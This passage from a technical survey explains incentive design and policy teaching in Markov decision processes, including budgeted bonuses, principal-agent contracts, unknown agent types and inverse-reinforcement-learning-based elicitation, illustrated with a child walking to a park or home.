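The last term is the same for every π, so the designer should choose the policy that maximises the sum of the two reward functions. Finding that policy is an ordinary MDP problem, which linear programming can solve. In the three-state example from the previous section, the child loses 3.6 by going home, so his parents should pay him to do so only if having him home is worth more than 3.6 to them. A budget makes the problem harder because money spent in one state is no longer available in another. The calculation also doesn't cover the case where bonuses attach only to states, because such bonuses can cost more than the agent's loss.

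Savas, Gupta and colleagues, in *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives*, studied a similar problem in which the designer wants the agent to reach a goal, knows the agent's rewards and has no budget limit. The designer first makes success as likely as possible, then minimises the expected payments. Under some assumptions, a series of linear programs solves this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Savas and colleagues note that Zhang and Parkes had left the complexity of this problem open, but Zhang and Parkes's problem is slightly different, because their designer would accept a worse outcome if it saved enough money.

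### Getting close to the best

Some kinds of problem with a budget have fast methods that come provably close to the best result. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* gives two such methods, for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Its budget limits the total bonuses on offer, whether or not the agent collects them. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of three equally likely states, with bonuses of 10, 20 and 30. These bonuses use 60 units of the budget, although the expected payment is only 20.

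One method, called STAR, applies to tree-shaped problems, which are still NP-hard when chance affects where the agent goes. STAR divides the budget into small units and works backwards from the end of the tree. For each state and each number of units, it records the most the designer can get from there on. To do this, it needs to know two things:

- **What it costs to change the agent's action in this state.** This is the agent's loss from taking the new action once and then following its original policy. Because of the indifference observation in the previous section, the cheapest bonuses later in the tree don't affect this cost.
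- **How to divide the remaining units among the possible next states.** STAR finds the best division by building up another table.

Rounding to whole units wastes a little money in each state, so STAR uses a slightly larger budget. With (1 + α) times the original budget, the designer gets at least as much value as the best incentives would have achieved with the original. For 100 states and 10 per cent extra, STAR divides the original budget into 1,000 units. Allowing this extra money avoids the problem in the knapsack example, where a budget very slightly too small reduced the designer's value from 220 to 180.

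The other method, DFAR, is for problems where the result of every action is certain but different paths can lead to the same state. Working backwards with a budget fails here, because a state with two predecessors could end up with two different bonuses for the same action. DFAR instead records how much each path is worth to the agent and to the designer, and drops any path that is no better than another for either of them. The designer can induce a path if the agent loses no more than the budget by taking it instead of its best path. In one example, three paths are worth 8, 7 and 6 to the agent and 2, 3.5 and 5 to the designer. The designer gets 2 with a budget of 0, 3.5 with a budget of 1, and 5 with a budget of 2.

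To keep these lists short, DFAR rounds rewards to multiples of a small number ε. If the rewards are already multiples of ε, the answer is exact. Otherwise, in a problem with H steps, DFAR may need Hε more budget and may still fall short of the best value by up to Hε.

A simulation compared DFAR with an exhaustive search on 10,000 random problems, each with five layers of ten states and ten actions per state. With no budget, the designer averaged 2.5 out of a possible 5, because the agent's preferences were unrelated to the designer's. DFAR's results approached the optimum as ε shrank. This supports the theory but is weak evidence about real applications, because the problems were small enough to search exhaustively and their rewards were random. The guarantees also don't cover problems that have both chance and merging paths, such as a grid where the child sometimes wanders in the wrong direction.

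### Paying for outcomes when actions are hidden

Bonuses for actions only work if the designer can see what the agent does. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) considers a designer who sees only the outcomes. In each state, the designer offers a contract that specifies a non-negative payment for every possible outcome. The agent sees the contract and chooses an action, which determines the probability of each outcome. The outcome then determines the payment and the probabilities of the next state. There is no budget, but payments are subtracted from the designer's reward.

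In their example, the agent can make an effort at a cost of 0.8, which raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.1 to 0.9. The good outcome is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the designer, so the designer gets 1.4 on average when the agent makes the effort. If the designer could see the agent's effort, it would pay 0.8 for it and keep 0.6.

If the designer can pay only for the good outcome, an amount b, the agent expects 0.9b − 0.8 with effort and 0.1b without. Effort is worthwhile for the agent once b reaches 1. The designer then pays 0.9 on average and keeps 0.5, while the agent is 0.1 better off than it would be without a contract. Hidden actions therefore cost the designer 0.1, because an agent that made no effort would still be paid if the good outcome happened by luck.

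The example has a second step, in which the agent faces the same choice again. The designer could promise to offer the second contract only if the first outcome was good. The agent expects to gain 0.1 from that contract, so the first payment can fall to 0.9. Over both steps the designer would keep about 1.06, compared with 1.00 if it always offered the contract. But after a bad first outcome, the designer would have to withhold a contract that earns it 0.5 and settle for about 0.16. An agent that expects the designer to act in its own interest wouldn't believe this threat.

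Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the agent always responds as well as it can and, in every state, the designer offers the contract that is best for it from then on. The designer may get less this way than it would by making a binding promise. Zhang and Parkes instead have the designer fix all its incentives in advance.

The algorithm starts with any set of contracts, such as no payments, and finds the agent's best response to every contract it might be offered, assuming that later contracts stay the same. It then finds the designer's best contracts given those responses, and repeats. With T steps, this takes at most T + 1 rounds, because the contracts settle one step at a time, working backwards from the last. Within each state, a linear program finds the cheapest contract that makes the agent prefer a particular action. Because no shared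 budget links the states, the designer doesn't have to solve a knapsack problem.

For larger problems, Ivanov and colleagues replace the exact calculations with Q-learning, which estimates Q values from experience, and store the estimates in neural networks. A small error in the estimates can make a contract pay slightly too little, which may lead the agent to choose a completely different action. The researchers show that small extra payments, which they call "nudging", can protect against this. On randomly generated decision trees, the learned contracts came within 1 to 2 per cent of the best possible result even without nudging, when tested on an agent that responded perfectly. The contracts recommended the best action in only about 90 per cent of states, so the mistakes were probably in states that the agent rarely reached or that mattered little.

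A harder test used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. Each agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Selfish agents take each other's coins, which lowers their combined reward. The designer aimed to maximise this combined reward with the smallest possible payments. The learned contracts matched the total reached by fully cooperative agents, with payments of just over 30 per cent of that total. A simpler scheme paid out the same proportion at a constant rate and achieved a much lower total, because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

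Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch under these contracts, and the new agents followed the designer's recommendations in about 80 to 90 per cent of states. This is good evidence that the contracts didn't depend on the particular agents used to design them. However, the Coin Game experiment didn't include hidden actions, and the designer could see the agents' estimated values during training. On a smaller grid, the method also needed a form of nudging to work well.

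### When the designer doesn't know the agent's type

Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, consider an agent that belongs to one of several types. The designer knows the rewards of each type but not which type it faces. At each step it offers bonuses for some of the actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, including any bonus. The designer wants the agent to reach a target state with the highest possible probability, whatever its type, and to minimise the expected total payment to the most expensive type. The designer has no budget limit. Savas and colleagues show that the problem is no easier if the agent instead plans a fixed number of steps at a time.

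A simple solution is to choose a route to the target and always offer enough to persuade the most reluctant type of agent. This is quick to calculate but often wasteful, because the agent's choices can reveal its type, which lets the designer offer less later.

In one example, a shop wants to sell four products to a customer who may be one of three types. The best plan begins with a discount on product 1, which isn't a priority for any type. It then offers equal discounts on the other three products, and the customer's choice depends on their type, with one type buying product 2 and another buying product 3. The shop bases its next discount on what the customer has bought.

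Savas and colleagues proved that finding the cheapest plan is, in general, PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Those problems include all NP problems and probably many harder ones. The proof uses logical formulas of the form "there is a value of x₁ such that, for every value of x₂, there is a value of x₃ …". The designer's offers set the odd-numbered variables, chance sets the even-numbered ones, and each clause of the formula becomes a type of agent. The designer can keep its costs low for every type only if the formula is true. The extra difficulty comes from having to plan a response to every chance outcome.

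Restricting what the designer can offer makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. The table shows the results. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but their proposed solutions can be checked quickly.

| What the designer can offer | Complexity | Still as hard even if |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses that depend on everything so far | PSPACE-hard | – |
| Bonuses that depend only on the current state | NP-complete | Every action has a certain result |
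| The same, but for only one action in each state | NP-complete | Each type's rewards are the same in every state |

The problem becomes easy if there is a *dominant type*, which needs at least as large a bonus as any other type for every action in every state. An offer that persuades this type persuades all the others, so the designer can act as if it were facing the dominant type. Knowing the true type wouldn't reduce the designer's worst-case cost. One linear program then finds the lowest expected cost, and a second finds the fastest plan with that cost, which rules out plans where the agent loops without adding to the cost.

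There may be no dominant type if agents object to different things. Savas and colleagues describe a ridesharing company that wants a driver to move to a particular part of Austin, Texas. One type of driver dislikes long distances, another dislikes congestion, and a third dislikes both. With 54 zones and bonuses that depend only on the current zone, their mixed integer program ran out of memory after six hours. A method that looks for a locally optimal solution took about 26 minutes, and its plan cost at most 1.52 times as much as the best one. The true gap may be smaller, because this limit compares the plan's cost with what a company that knew the driver's type would have to pay.

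## How can a designer learn preferences it cannot ask about?

The methods in the last two sections require the designer to know the agent's reward function, or at least the types it might belong to. Most parents know neither, but they can see where their child walks. Applying the IRL constraints to these observations narrows down his possible rewards, but usually not enough to choose a bonus.

### Why watching is not enough

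In the three-state example, the child chooses between the park and home, and his discount factor is 0.9. Suppose his parents know that the park gives him a reward of 1 per step, but not what home gives him. He goes to the park, so home gives him at most 1. If home gives him 0.99, a bonus of just over 0.01 per step will bring him home, for a discounted total of about 0.09. If home gives him nothing, the bonus must exceed 1 per step, for a discounted total of more than 9. He goes to the park in both cases, so his parents can't tell from his choice how large the bonus must be.

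Multiplying all his rewards by ten wouldn't change his walk either, but it would multiply the necessary bonus by ten. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car buyer who won't be swayed by a five-dollar discount. A designer who has learned the relative sizes of the buyer's rewards, but not their scale, could easily make such an offer. This problem doesn't arise when inverse reinforcement learning is used to make a machine copy an expert, because the machine can use any reward function that reproduces the expert's behaviour, apart from trivial ones such as zero everywhere.

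Incentives reveal the scale because the designer knows how large they are. If the child turns down a bonus of 0.3 per step and accepts 0.5, the park is worth between 0.3 and 0.5 per step more to him than home. The designer still can't detect a constant added to his reward in every state, because it would never change his response to any bonus. This is harmless here, since it doesn't affect which bonuses work.

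### Why not ask?

Zhang and Parkes think direct questions, such as the parents asking the child how much he likes each square, suit environment design poorly. Economists and computer scientists have used such questions successfully in auctions and user interface design, but when one state leads to another, it is hard to say how much a single state is worth in itself. Asking about whole policies is no easier, because there are so many and the agent has probably considered only a few. Questions are also intrusive, and the agent may ignore them. Watching behaviour avoids these problems, and it works even if the agent doesn't understand its own preferences, so long as it eventually settles on the behaviour that serves them best.

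Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, instead try to make the questions easier. Their software plans on a user's behalf and needs to know the user's rewards. People find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences, and they tend to confuse the immediate reward in a state with the value of what it leads to. The software therefore asks only yes-or-no questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", and stops once further precision wouldn't improve the plan much.

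The software uses *minimax regret* to decide when to stop. A plan's regret is how much worse it is than the best plan under the user's true rewards. These rewards are unknown, so the software calculates each plan's largest possible regret and picks the plan with the smallest one.

Suppose the software has to send somebody either to the park, which is worth 1 per step, or home, which is worth between 0.5 and 1.2 per step. The total value from the start is 9 for the park and between 4.5 and 10.8 for home. Choosing the park could lose at most 1.8, while choosing home could lose 4.5, so the software chooses the park. It then asks whether home is worth at least 0.85 per step. If the answer is no, the park is the better choice and the largest possible regret falls to zero. Home could still be worth anywhere from 0.5 to just under 0.85 per step, but narrowing that range wouldn't change the choice.

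In larger problems, the software also has to decide which reward to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compared two rules. One picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. The other first multiplies each range by how often the agent would take the corresponding action in the corresponding state, under either the current plan or the alternative that would make the user regret the current plan most. They tested both rules on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards.

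The second rule needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal plan, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. By the end, the total width of the ranges was still 68 per cent of its original value, compared with 16 per cent under the first rule. Most of the rewards got no questions, while a few important ones got up to eight. In a second test, the software had to divide computing resources between two servers. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs.

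These results suggest that a planner can ignore most of an agent's preferences. But the simulated users always answered correctly, and even 50 questions is a lot to ask a child. Regan and Boutilier describe policy teaching as essentially a form of reward elicitation in which the planner changes the agent's rewards instead of asking questions, and learns from how its behaviour changes.

### Guess, offer, observe

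For a fixed target policy, the active indirect elicitation of Zhang and Parkes works as follows:

1. Observe the agent's current policy and write down the IRL constraints. These describe every reward function that would make the policy optimal.
2. Keep only the reward functions for which some admissible incentive would make the agent prefer the target policy by at least the margin ε.
3. Guess one of the remaining reward functions, and offer an incentive that would work if the guess were right. If none remain, stop and report failure.
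4. Observe the agent's new policy. If it is the target, stop.
5. If not, the guess was wrong. The new policy must be optimal for the agent's true rewards plus the incentive, which gives a new set of IRL constraints. Discard every reward function that violates them and return to step 3.

The second step saves effort. If the child likes the park so much that no bonus his parents can offer would bring him home, they don't need to find out exactly how much he likes it.

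The fifth step can rule out many possible rewards at once. An answer to a direct question usually adds one constraint, while a new policy adds one for every alternative action in every state. On the child's grid of 16 squares with five actions, that makes 64 constraints, though many may be redundant. This assumes the parents observe his whole policy, including what he would do on squares he never visits. If they see only his walks, they learn less, though Zhang and Parkes suggest that samples of the agent's paths could still give an approximate picture of its rewards.

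### The park and home again

Suppose the parents have a budget of 4 and use a margin of 0.1, as before. Home is worth 0.6 per step to the child, but they don't know this. To keep the example simple, we assume they know his other rewards.

They learn from the child's first walk to the park that home is worth at most 1. A bonus at home uses up 9 times its per-step amount from the budget, so it can be at most 0.444 per step. The reward at home and the bonus must add up to 1.01 to make home better than the park by the required margin, so they can succeed only if home is worth at least 0.566. They guess the midpoint of the remaining range each time and offer a bonus of 1.01 minus their guess.

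| Round | Possible rewards at home | Guess | Bonus offered | Where the child goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.566 to 1.000 | 0.783 | 0.227 | Park |
| 2 | 0.566 to 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.341 | Park |
| 3 | 0.566 to 0.659 | 0.612 | 0.398 | Park |
| 4 | 0.566 to 0.602 | 0.584 | 0.426 | Home |

After he refuses the first offer, the parents know that home plus 0.227 is worth no more to him than the park, so home gives him at most 0.773. The third offer falls short by only 0.002 per step. The fourth succeeds and costs about 3.83. If they had known his rewards, the lower limit would have been 3.6, or 3.69 with the margin.

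The parents stop there, even though their last guess was wrong and they know only that home is worth between 0.574 and 0.602 to him. They could keep trying smaller bonuses to save money, but this version of the problem requires only an admissible incentive that works.

If home were worth only 0.5 to him, the child would refuse all four offers and then a fifth of 0.440. No possible reward would remain, and the parents would correctly conclude that they couldn't bring him home within their budget. If home were worth 0.558, he would also refuse all five offers, although a bonus of 0.443 would have worked and was within the budget. The parents would miss it because the method finds a solution only if there is one that satisfies the margin.

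The method also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose the child goes to the park on the fourth walk out of habit. The parents conclude that home is worth at most 0.574, which rules out the true value. Their next offer of 0.440 happens to be large enough anyway. If he slips a second time, they have no possible rewards left and wrongly give up. Zhang and Parkes mention, as future work, a Bayesian version that would give each reward function a probability. A single slip would then make the true rewards less likely without ruling them out.

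The parents had only one bonus to set, so they could have offered 0.444 per step in the first round without learning anything, because if any bonus within their budget works, the largest one does. Learning becomes necessary when the designer has to divide a budget. In the knapsack example from the previous section, suppose the designer has a budget of 52 and wants the agent to take the items that weigh 20 and 30, but doesn't know their weights. If it offers 26 for each, the agent takes the lighter one and leaves the other. The designer now knows that the first weighs at most 26 and the second at least 26, so it should shift some of the budget from the first to the second.

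### How many rounds can it take?

Instead of guessing midpoints, the parents could always guess the highest value still possible, which means offering 0.01, then 0.02, and so on. They would need about 41 rounds to reach a bonus that works, ten times as many as with midpoints, but that bonus would cost 3.69, the least their margin allows.

Zhang and Parkes proved that the method always finishes, however the designer chooses its guesses. The argument depends on the margin. If every reward changes by at most δ, the value of any policy changes by at most δ/(1 − γ). The difference between the Q values of two actions depends on two such values one step later, so it changes by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). With the margin ε measured in Q values, this change is too small to reverse the agent's preference as long as

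δ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/(2γ).

An incentive that works for the guessed rewards therefore also works for any rewards within δ of them in every state. If the agent does not respond as intended, the designer can rule out all of these rewards at once. They form a *hypercube* with sides of length 2δ, which is a square when there are two states and a cube when there are three.

We can divide the space of possible rewards into cells with sides of length δ. A wrong guess rules out its whole cell, so no two wrong guesses can lie in the same cell. The number of rounds therefore can't exceed the number of cells, which is finite if the rewards are bounded.

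This guarantees that the process ends, but not that it ends soon. Zhang and Parkes put the number of cells at (Rmax/δ)^|S|, where Rmax is the largest possible size of a reward and |S| is the number of states. With values close to those in their simulations (16 states, Rmax = 4, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.01), there are about 10⁵² cells.

The bound is much lower if the designer guesses the *centroid*, or centre of mass, of the remaining rewards. The set of remaining rewards is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. When the agent refuses an offer, the new constraints leave a smaller convex set that doesn't include the guess, so a flat cut can separate the guess from everything that remains. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any such cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37 per cent, on each side. Each refusal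 therefore removes at least 37 per cent of the possibilities, and the number of rounds is at most

|S| · log_b(Rmax/δ), where b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58.

With the same numbers as before, this is about 263. The park example had only one unknown reward, so the centroid was the midpoint and each refusal removed slightly more than half of the range.

Calculating the exact centroid is extremely hard when there are many states, so Zhang and Parkes average a random sample of the remaining reward functions, with a sample size proportional to the number of states. This still removes a constant fraction of the volume each time, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The calculation takes polynomial time, but the work grows with the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by up to 64. Zhang and Parkes doubted that the method would be practical for large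 problems.

They therefore proposed a shortcut called *two-sided slack maximisation*. The designer chooses a guess well inside the set of remaining rewards and an incentive that would make the target policy win by a wide margin if the guess were right. If the agent still refuses, the designer can rule out a large region around the guess. In the park example, the parents could have offered 0.3 in the first round instead of 0.227. A refusal would then have shown that home was worth at most 0.7, rather than at most 0.773. When the target policy is fixed, a linear program finds the guess and the incentive together, so each round is quick to compute. The shortcut comes with no comparable bound on the number of rounds.

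### When there is no fixed target

In value-based policy teaching, the designer wants the best behaviour it can induce with limited incentives, but doesn't know in advance what that is. A successful offer therefore no longer ends the search. Suppose the parents would like the child to come straight home, but think the best they can do is persuade him to come home by way of the park. They offer a bonus for that, and he does exactly as they predicted. Their guess about his rewards may still be wrong, and a bonus within their limit might have persuaded him to take a better route.

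Zhang and Parkes handle this by keeping a record of the best result so far. In each round, the designer guesses a reward function for which some incentive would beat the record by at least a small amount κ, and tries that incentive. If the agent behaves as predicted, the record rises. If not, its behaviour refutes the guess. The search ends when no remaining reward function allows an improvement of κ. The best result found is then within κ of the best that any incentive with margin ε could have achieved.

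The record could rise by as little as κ each time, so the 2009 framework of Zhang and colleagues uses a binary search. The designer starts with a lower and an upper limit on the value it could achieve, and tries to reach the value halfway between them. If it succeeds, it raises the lower limit, and if it runs out of possible explanations for the agent's behaviour, it lowers the upper limit. With a range from 0 to 8 and κ = 0.5, four changes to the limits are enough.

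How long each attempt takes depends on what the designer knows about the agent. Zhang and colleagues proved three results, which apply to any agent with a known, fixed decision function:

- **The agent is one of finitely many types.** Every round either changes a limit or eliminates a type. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of changes plus the number of types. With five types and the limits above, this is nine.
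- **The agent's parameters could be any point in a bounded region.** The designer offers only changes that would still work if each parameter were off by up to ε/2. The hypercube argument then applies, so the search is certain to end, but it could take a very long time.
- **The remaining region is always convex.** The designer can then use centroids, and the number of rounds is at most the number of changes to the limits multiplied by a logarithmic term. With ten unknown parameters, each known to within 100 times ε, and four changes, the bound is 408.

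The third result also needs an efficient way to calculate where to cut, and its guarantee is slightly weaker. The second result guarantees a value within κ of the best that is robust to errors of up to ε/2, while the third uses the best that is robust to errors of up to ε as its benchmark. The designer needs this larger margin to know when to stop, because a region's volume can keep shrinking forever without reaching zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore place each cut so that it never removes the small hypercube around the true parameters. If the remaining volume falls below the hypercube's volume, the target value was unachievable.

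Convexity is the most restrictive of these conditions. When the designer would accept several behaviours, it may be able to afford to induce each one for a different set of preferences, and these sets needn't connect. The centroid can then fall in a gap between them, where the designer can't afford to induce any acceptable behaviour. The problem often disappears when there is a single target. For an agent that solves a linear program with unknown costs, Zhang and colleagues showed that the region is always convex if the designer wants one particular decision and its goal is linear, and that every step then takes polynomial time.

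### Tests on simulated agents

Zhang and Parkes tested the value-based method on the child's walk home, in versions with up to 16 states. They compared four combinations of guess and incentive. The guess was either well inside the set of possible rewards or the one that promised the parents the most value. The incentive either maximized the margin by which the intended policy beat the alternatives or didn't. They averaged the results over ten random instances for each setting and stopped any search that hadn't finished after 50 rounds.

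Two-sided slack maximisation, which used both a central guess and a wide margin, worked best. It averaged fewer than seven rounds at every problem size, including the rounds needed to prove that no better incentive existed. Choosing the most promising guess and then a wide margin also worked well. Choosing the most promising guess alone did badly on the smaller problems because it neither found a good policy nor ruled out much in the early rounds. On the larger problems, all four methods averaged fewer than 15 rounds.

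Seven rounds is far below the theoretical limits. Even the logarithmic bound, which applies to the easier problem with a fixed target, was 263 for a similar case. One likely reason is that the designer needs to know only which bonuses work, and most details of the agent's rewards don't affect this, as Regan and Boutilier also found. But each setting had only ten instances, and the simulated child satisfied every assumption of the model, so the results show only that the search is fast when the model is right.

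The fixed-target method scaled to larger problems. In a simulated advertising network, an advertiser offered a website's publisher incentives to arrange its links in a particular way. Zhang and Parkes reported that the method needed around ten rounds on average for problems with up to 100 states. Zhang and colleagues used a similar network in their 2009 paper on policy teaching to demonstrate search methods based on linear programs.

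The same paper's extensions to *partial observations* and *partial target policies* would suit an advertiser who sees only the pages with its own advertisements and doesn't care how the publisher arranges the rest.

Both extensions matter in practice because the basic method needs complete policies. The IRL constraints contain the matrix Pπ, which has a row for each state. If the designer hasn't seen what the agent does in some state, that row is unknown, and the constraints are no longer linear in the unknowns. A partial target likewise leaves rows of the target's matrix unspecified, so the designer has to choose how to fill them, and some choices may require much smaller incentives than others.

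### Learning from several environments

Active indirect elicitation doesn't require bonuses. Zhang and Parkes point out that the designer could instead change the available actions or the transitions, then write down the IRL constraints for the modified environment. The agent's rewards are still the only unknown, so the hypercube argument still works, at least if the set of states stays the same. The centroid bound also holds if the set of rewards for which some admissible change would induce the desired behaviour is convex.

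Different changes to the environment or rewards can reveal different preferences. Suppose the child could also go to a friend's house, which he likes less than the park. While the park is open, he goes to the park, so his parents can't tell whether he prefers his friend's house to home. They could find out by offering large bonuses both at the friend's house and at home, but they could also find out without bonuses by closing the park for a day.

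Bonuses can't reveal everything about an agent's rewards. If rewards attach to state-action pairs, they may include a potential-based term of the kind used in reward shaping. This term never affects the ranking of the policies, whatever bonus the designer adds, so the agent's responses to bonuses can't reveal it. Changing the transitions can reveal it, because the size of the term for each action depends on where that action used to lead, and a term that cancelled out in the old environment generally won't cancel out in the new one. The designer can ignore the term if they only add bonuses, but it matters if they plan to build a fence, because two reward functions that predict the same response to every bonus may predict different responses to the fence.

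Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a related problem with different roles. A machine acts on behalf of a person in a series of tasks, and tries to minimise the number of tasks in which it surprises the person by doing worse than they would have. The person's reward function combines an intrinsic part, which is the same in every task, with a part specific to each task. For example, a dislike of busy roads might be intrinsic, while the benefit of reaching the chemist before it closes is specific to one errand.

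The structure is the same as in policy teaching, with the intrinsic part in place of R and the task-specific part in place of Δ. In both problems, a change in the second part can reveal something about the first. But the parents want to change the child's behaviour, while the machine is meant to reproduce the person's behaviour in tasks it hasn't seen.

This affects how much each must learn. After their fourth offer, the parents' best guess was that home was worth 0.584 to the child, which was accurate enough to bring him home with a bonus of 0.426. But if a new task came with a bonus of 0.41, they would predict that he goes to the park, since 0.584 + 0.41 is less than 1, and he would actually go home. Amin and colleagues note that failing to identify the true reward function leaves us uncertain how well and how safely a machine will perform when it applies what it has learned to other tasks.

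Amin and colleagues consider several ways of choosing the tasks. A machine that can pick its own tasks is in a similar position to a designer who picks incentives, because it can look for tasks that distinguish between the remaining explanations. If somebody else sets the tasks, the machine has to wait for informative ones, but it loses nothing in the meantime because a wrong belief counts against it only when it leads to a wrong action.

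### What learning costs

In each round of elicitation, the agent may not do what the designer wants. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may prefer to get results after few interactions, but they leave this preference out of the designer's goal and instead look for methods that need few rounds. Counting rounds is a reasonable substitute if the designer loses about the same amount in each round.

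In the park example, the three refused offers cost the parents no money, because the child never collected the bonus, but the parents lost three walks. Suppose each round is one complete walk and having the child at home is worth 6 to them. Offering the full budget of 4 immediately gives them a net value of 2 per walk. Guessing midpoints gives them nothing for three walks and about 2.17 per walk after that, so it takes 40 walks to overtake the full offer. Starting at 0.01 and raising the bonus by 0.01 each time would eventually give them 2.31 per walk, but it would take about 600 walks to overtake the midpoint method. The best method depends on how long the arrangement will last, which the number of rounds until the first success doesn't measure.

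Failed offers can also cost money. In the knapsack example, the designer offered 26 for each item and had to pay 26 for the lighter one, although the agent didn't follow the target policy. The cost may even exceed the budget, because the limit in the 2008 papers applies to what the agent would collect by following the intended policy. Suppose the parents put a bonus of 1 on a road square two steps from school, expecting the child to pass through once. With a discount factor of 0.7, this should cost 0.49, but it costs 1.63 if they have misjudged his preferences and he stands there indefinitely. The parents can withdraw the bonus in the next round, but a cautious designer would also check what each offer could cost under the other explanations it hasn't ruled out.

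This is a version of the exploration-exploitation trade-off in machine learning. At every step, the designer has to choose between an incentive it knows will work and one from which it might learn how to pay less. Regan and Boutilier avoid the trade-off because their software can ask about any state and action before it acts. A designer that learns only from behaviour has to make an offer to learn anything, and the agent may collect the payment.

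## What can a designer change besides rewards?

Parents who can't afford enough snacks could lock the gate to the park. More generally, a designer can change how much money or time an action takes, for example with a toll or a shorter queue. The designer can also add or remove actions, or change the transition probabilities so that an action still exists but works less often, as on a muddy path. Another option is to change the physical layout by moving a wall or a shelf. An MDP represents a wall as missing actions, or as moves that leave the agent where it was, so a change of layout is a change to the actions or transition probabilities.

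A gate and a bonus can produce the same behaviour at very different prices. In the three-state example, going to the park is worth 9 to the child at the start and going home is worth 5.4, so a bonus has to make up 3.6. Suppose the parents instead lock the park gate most of the time, and a child who finds it locked waits one step at the start and then tries again. If the gate is open with probability p at each attempt, heading for the park is worth V, where

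V = 0.9 × (10p + (1 − p)V), which gives V = 9p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

This falls below 5.4 once p is below about 0.13, so the child goes home and the parents pay nothing. But the gate leaves him with 5.4 instead of 9, while the smallest bonus that works would leave him about as well off as before, so the loss falls on him rather than on his parents.

### Changing costs: an agent that solves a linear program

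The agent in the 2009 framework paper by Zhang and colleagues doesn't move between states. It decides how much of each activity to do, written xⱼ for activity j, so as to minimise

Σ (cⱼ + eⱼ) · xⱼ.

Linear constraints describe what the agent has to get done, and the amount of each activity, xⱼ, has a lower and an upper limit. The internal cost cⱼ is the agent's own dislike of the activity. The external cost eⱼ covers things like time, distance and money, which a designer may be able to alter. The designer adds Δⱼ to eⱼ, with a limit on each Δⱼ and a budget for the total, Σ Δⱼxⱼ.

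Suppose a driver must make one trip and can take a short route at a cost of 1 or a long route at a cost of 2, counting both internal and external costs. The driver takes the short route, but the town wants the traffic on the long one. A toll of 1.2 on the short route raises its cost to 2.2, so the driver switches to the long route. A subsidy of 1.2 on the long route has the same effect by lowering its cost to 0.8. The toll uses none of the budget because the driver never pays it, while the town pays the whole subsidy. If the town may not raise any cost, it can only use the subsidy.

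Finding such changes is a case of *inverse optimisation*, which starts from a decision and finds costs that make it the best one. IRL does the same for policies in an MDP. Zhang and colleagues took their conditions from *Inverse optimization* (2001) by Ravindra Ahuja and James Orlin. The conditions rest on the standard fact that a decision in a linear program is optimal exactly when some set of weights on the agent's requirements proves that no other decision is better.

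The driver has one requirement, to make the trip, so there is one price, y. An activity that the agent avoids must cost at least y, and an activity that it does to the upper limit must cost at most y. The long route is therefore an optimal choice if some y satisfies

cost of the long route ≤ y ≤ cost of the short route.

At the original costs, y would have to be at least 2 and at most 1, which is impossible. With the toll, any y between 2 and 2.2 works. In larger problems, the comparison is between an activity's cost and the total price of the requirements it helps to meet.

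The designer's problem is easy because the target is fixed. The designer knows which activities are at their limits in the target decision, and so which inequality applies to each one. The only unknowns are the prices and the changes Δⱼ, and the conditions never multiply one unknown by another, so the problem is another linear program and can be solved in polynomial time. If the designer also had to choose the target, it would have to decide which activities should be at their limits, and yes-or-no choices of this kind made value-based policy teaching hard.

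A toll of exactly 1 would leave a tie. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues require the target to stay optimal when any single cost rises or falls by slightly more than nε/2, where n is the number of activities. This takes 2n + 1 copies of the conditions, which is still manageable. The shift grows with n because the test changes one cost at a time but must cover errors of up to ε/2 in all the costs at once. With two routes and ε = 0.1, the toll must be just over 1.1. The driver then takes the long route even if the town has misjudged both costs by 0.05 in the unfavourable direction.

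The designer can also look for the smallest change, as long as the size of a change is measured linearly. If the town minimises the sum of the changes, the total is about 1.1, which it can split between a toll and a subsidy in any way. If it instead minimises the largest single change, the toll and the subsidy are each about 0.55.

### Changing where actions lead

*Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) studies a designer who changes only the transition probabilities, not the agent's rewards. In one example, a parent teaches a child to ride a bicycle. Promising sweets makes the child try harder but doesn't help with balance. Safety wheels help because they change how the bicycle responds, and the parent can raise them little by little.

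In one model, the agent revises its policy in rounds, and the designer can adjust the environment's transitions before each round. The agent is unaware of the designer and plans as if the current environment will never change. The designer has a target policy and receives a penalty each round that depends on how much it has changed the environment and how far the agent's policy is from the target.

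Both parts of this cost use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution p differs from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · ln(p(i)/q(i)).

It is zero when the two are equal. Rabinovich and colleagues compare what happens now, with the adjusted transitions and the agent's current policy, to the ideal, in which the agent follows the target policy in the original environment. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the cost splits in two:

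cost = average KL(adjusted transitions‖original transitions) + average KL(agent's policy‖target policy).

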